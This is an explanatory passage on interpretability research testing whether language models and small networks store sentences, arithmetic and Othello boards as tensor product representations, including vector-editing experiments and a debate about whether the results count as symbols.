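A language model produces a vector for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at every layer. McCoy and colleagues studied the vector for the full stop, because it can draw on the whole sentence before it. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then replaced the vector with a tensor product representation (TPR) fitted to it. They tested seven open models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b.

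For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect reconstruction. For lists of three to five nouns, two-way positions did about as well as the models' own vectors. For the third set, which had more varied sentences with passives, relative clauses and several verbs, two-way positions worked much better than syntactic roles, which recorded each word's place in a parse tree.

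The decoder might have favoured word order because it had to output the words in order, so the team trained new decoders to output parse trees. Word positions still fitted best. At the full stop, these models seem to store a sentence mainly as an ordered list, whereas the designers of tree-based networks chose tree positions as the roles.

For the varied sentences, the decoder often did better with the fitted vectors than with the real ones it had trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model stores an imperfect TPR and that the fit removes the noise. That is plausible, but the TPR model also receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore a word that the full stop's vector had largely lost. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the missing information was in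 the original vector.

The fitted vectors can also miss much of the information in a model's real vectors. Zhang and McCoy fitted TPRs to models' vectors for simple subject–verb–object sentences and got R² values above 0.90 for models designed to produce sentence vectors, but only above 0.60 for three language models. Some of what the TPRs missed in the language models may be information about the next word, which those models have to predict but a sentence decoder doesn't need.

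### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

A separately trained decoder can't show whether the language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-OSS's own vectors while it worked on six tasks: solving arithmetic problems, drawing conclusions from syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning sentences into passives, the present tense or questions. The researchers kept the vectors for the fixed instructions but replaced those for the problem itself in all 25 layers, and GPT-OSS then wrote its answer.

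The most successful roles were based on the assumption that each token's vector stores that token and all the tokens before it. Each role specified both the position of the stored token and the position where it was stored. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "poet" contained "spy" in the role "subject noun, as stored at the object noun". With these roles, GPT-OSS's average accuracy with fitted vectors differed from its normal accuracy by at most 2.36%, in arithmetic. Simpler roles that described only a token's own position did worse, so the vectors evidently combine information about several tokens.

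GPT-OSS normally got 76% of the syllogisms right. Its accuracy was similar with the fitted vectors, but it may have gotten different questions wrong.

The researchers' program also did part of the interpretation. In arithmetic, it labelled each number with its position, whether it was negative and which operators came before it. GPT-OSS still had to calculate the answer, and it could do so in the new vectors it produced while writing. The experiment therefore gives better evidence of how the model can store a problem than of how it solves one.

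### Moving an adjective

Editing one part of a vector is a stronger test than replacing the whole. If GPT-OSS stores "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as a TPR, then subtracting "polite" as the object's adjective and adding it as the subject's adjective should have the same effect as changing the sentence:

new vector = old vector − (polite ⊗ object adjective) + (polite ⊗ subject adjective).

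In practice, the products also pass through the fitted linear step, and the researchers edited every later token that should contain the adjective. When GPT-OSS then converted such sentences to the present tense, it placed the adjective with the subject 98.0% of the time. Moving relative clauses worked 95.8% of the time, and moving prepositional phrases worked 89.2% of the time. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

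When the researchers edited only the vectors of the token they wanted to change, they could still replace a word almost as reliably, but moving a word worked much less often. Information about how words are arranged seems to be spread over more tokens than information about which words they are.

The edits might have moved the adjective by counting words and ignored grammar. To test this, the researchers compared two changes that both move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth:

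- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. Across eight pairs, each sentence's own edit succeeded at least 94% of the time. The other sentence's edit succeeded at most 7% of the time in twelve of the sixteen combinations, and between 38% and 61% in the other four, all of which involved relative clauses. GPT-OSS therefore uses grammatical structure in these tasks, even though word order fitted the full stop's vector better.

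### Pairs missing from the fit

DISCOVER can fit a network well even when the network does no real binding. A network might use a separate, unrelated vector for each pair, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, and represent a sentence as the sum of its pair vectors. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to exactly this kind of feature. McCoy and colleagues built a network with random, unrelated pair vectors, and DISCOVER fitted it well.

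To rule out this possibility, they left some pairs out of the data used to fit the TPR, so that C, for example, never appeared in third place. The fitted letter and role vectors should predict the missing pairs if the network combines letters and positions by a regular rule, but they can't if it has an unrelated vector for each pair. In this test, the fit failed completely on the network with random pair vectors but succeeded on a network with a genuine TPR.

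The researchers compared the results with a generous estimate of chance. Suppose a list has three missing pairs, and a decoder knows which three letters remain but not where they go. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to place them, so guessing would be right one time in six. Almost all the small networks and language models clearly beat chance when several pairs were missing. The exceptions included the ordinary transformer trained to interleave letters, the first layer of some language models, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. In a preliminary arithmetic test with two missing pairs, accuracy was 43%, below the 50% expected by chance.

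For the language models' full stops, success depended on how the researchers fitted the TPR. With five missing pairs, preliminary accuracy was 0% until they added a penalty that kept the role and filler vectors compact. The penalty raised accuracy to between 86% and 90%. Without it, the TPR model was flexible enough to learn each pair separately.

The networks had trained on the pairs that were left out of the fit. The test therefore shows that a network's code for familiar pairs is regular, but not how the network would handle a new pair. McCoy and colleagues illustrate the difference with word2vec, an early method that learns one vector per word, in which king − man + woman gives roughly the vector for queen. Word2vec stores these vectors in a lookup table, so if "queen" had never appeared in training, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place. Networks might likewise develop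 compositional codes only for the combinations they encounter, which would explain why a network can have such a code and still fail on combinations held out of training.

### Squares and pieces on a game board

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for roles and fillers in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on 20 million lists of moves from the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes could detect whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's.

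Those probes use 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions. Lee and colleagues instead trained a probe with one role vector for each square and one filler vector for each of the three states. It also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. When they compressed the linear probes to the same size by a standard method, their accuracy fell to 85%.

Any linear probe could make part of this saving without using roles. Only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so two directions per square, or 128 in total, would be enough. The TPR probe uses 52 × 2 = 104, so the structure that the squares share accounts for a smaller saving than the parameter counts suggest.

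The square vectors provide better evidence. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between squares, compared with 24% when the researchers replaced OthelloGPT's vectors with random codes for the same positions. The probe's form and the typical positions in the game explain some, but not all, of the pattern.

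Edits based on the TPR probe changed OthelloGPT's predicted moves almost without error, but so did edits based on the linear probes. Lee and colleagues conclude only that OthelloGPT's linear directions can be broken down into shared parts, not that the model itself stores the board as a TPR.

### What a good fit leaves open

Both methods need researchers to supply the roles. This is easy for a list or a board, but ordinary conversation has no obvious set of roles. An earlier version of DISCOVER learned its own roles, but nobody has yet applied it to language models on unrestricted text.

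A good fit also doesn't show exactly which operation binds roles to fillers. Several alternatives to the tensor product need less computation, and DISCOVER can fit all the main ones because they are special cases of a TPR followed by a linear step. For example, multiplying two vectors element by element, as the flat transformers with several objects learned to do, keeps only the diagonal of the tensor product's table. The evidence therefore supports a broad family of role–filler codes more than the TPR in particular.

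The fit also doesn't explain how the structure arose. In transformers, some of it may come from the design. *The Unstoppable Rise of Computational Linguistics in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that attention gives transformers a form of variable binding, and calls the transformer an "induced-structure model". On this view, a language model's architecture has built-in biases even though its vector space is flat.

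Multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, also showed TPR structure. They are weaker evidence than the GRU, though, because their input places the letters' vectors side by side in fixed slots. That arrangement is already a TPR, so the network only had to preserve it or adapt it to the task. The GRU receives every letter through the same weights, so it has to learn to encode the positions. However, its gates multiply numbers together, which may make binding easier to learn.

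### Are these symbols?

McCoy and colleagues see their results as evidence that advanced cognition needs symbols, since networks without built-in symbols learned to use them. They favour "limitivism", Smolensky's 1988 proposal that networks approach symbol systems without fully becoming them. They reject both the view that the success of neural networks makes symbolic theories unnecessary and Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a successful network must be an exact symbolic machine underneath. The edits to GPT-OSS are part of their evidence. These usually worked, which suggests that the model relies on something like symbols, but they failed about one time in ten, which wouldn't happen in an exact symbol system.

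The philosopher Raphaël Millière gives a different account in the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University. He agrees that networks use representations with constituents, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn offered a false choice between symbolic machinery and no structure. But he denies that modern networks implement a classical architecture, which joins discrete symbols. In his view, transformers combine vectors through "fuzzy variable binding", which attention makes possible. His earlier *Compositionality Without Classical Constituency* (2022) starts from a weaker principle of compositionality, that parts and syntax at least partly determine the meaning of at least some expressions.

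The two accounts are more similar than they sound, since both describe learned, approximate binding of vectors. They differ mainly on whether to call the result symbolic and on how much the departures from exact symbols matter. If the failed edits reflect random noise, a symbolic description captures most of what is important. If the departures help a model use context and statistical regularities, that description omits part of why the model succeeds. McCoy and colleagues think the second possibility is likely, but their tasks can't test it because a simple symbolic program could solve all of them perfectly. The GRU results show that a network can learn a role–filler code without attention, though language models may still use attention to produce theirs.

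*Tensors and compositionality in neural systems* (2019) argues from simulations and two experiments that people don't bind words in this way, because multiplication makes a filler's code depend on its role. For example, if two role vectors are at right angles, the tables for the same filler in those roles have zero similarity until they are unbound.

McCoy and colleagues also caution against concluding that built-in structure is unnecessary. Language models learn from far more words than a child hears, and the people who wrote those words may themselves think in symbols. A learner with only a child's experience might still need a bias towards symbolic structure.
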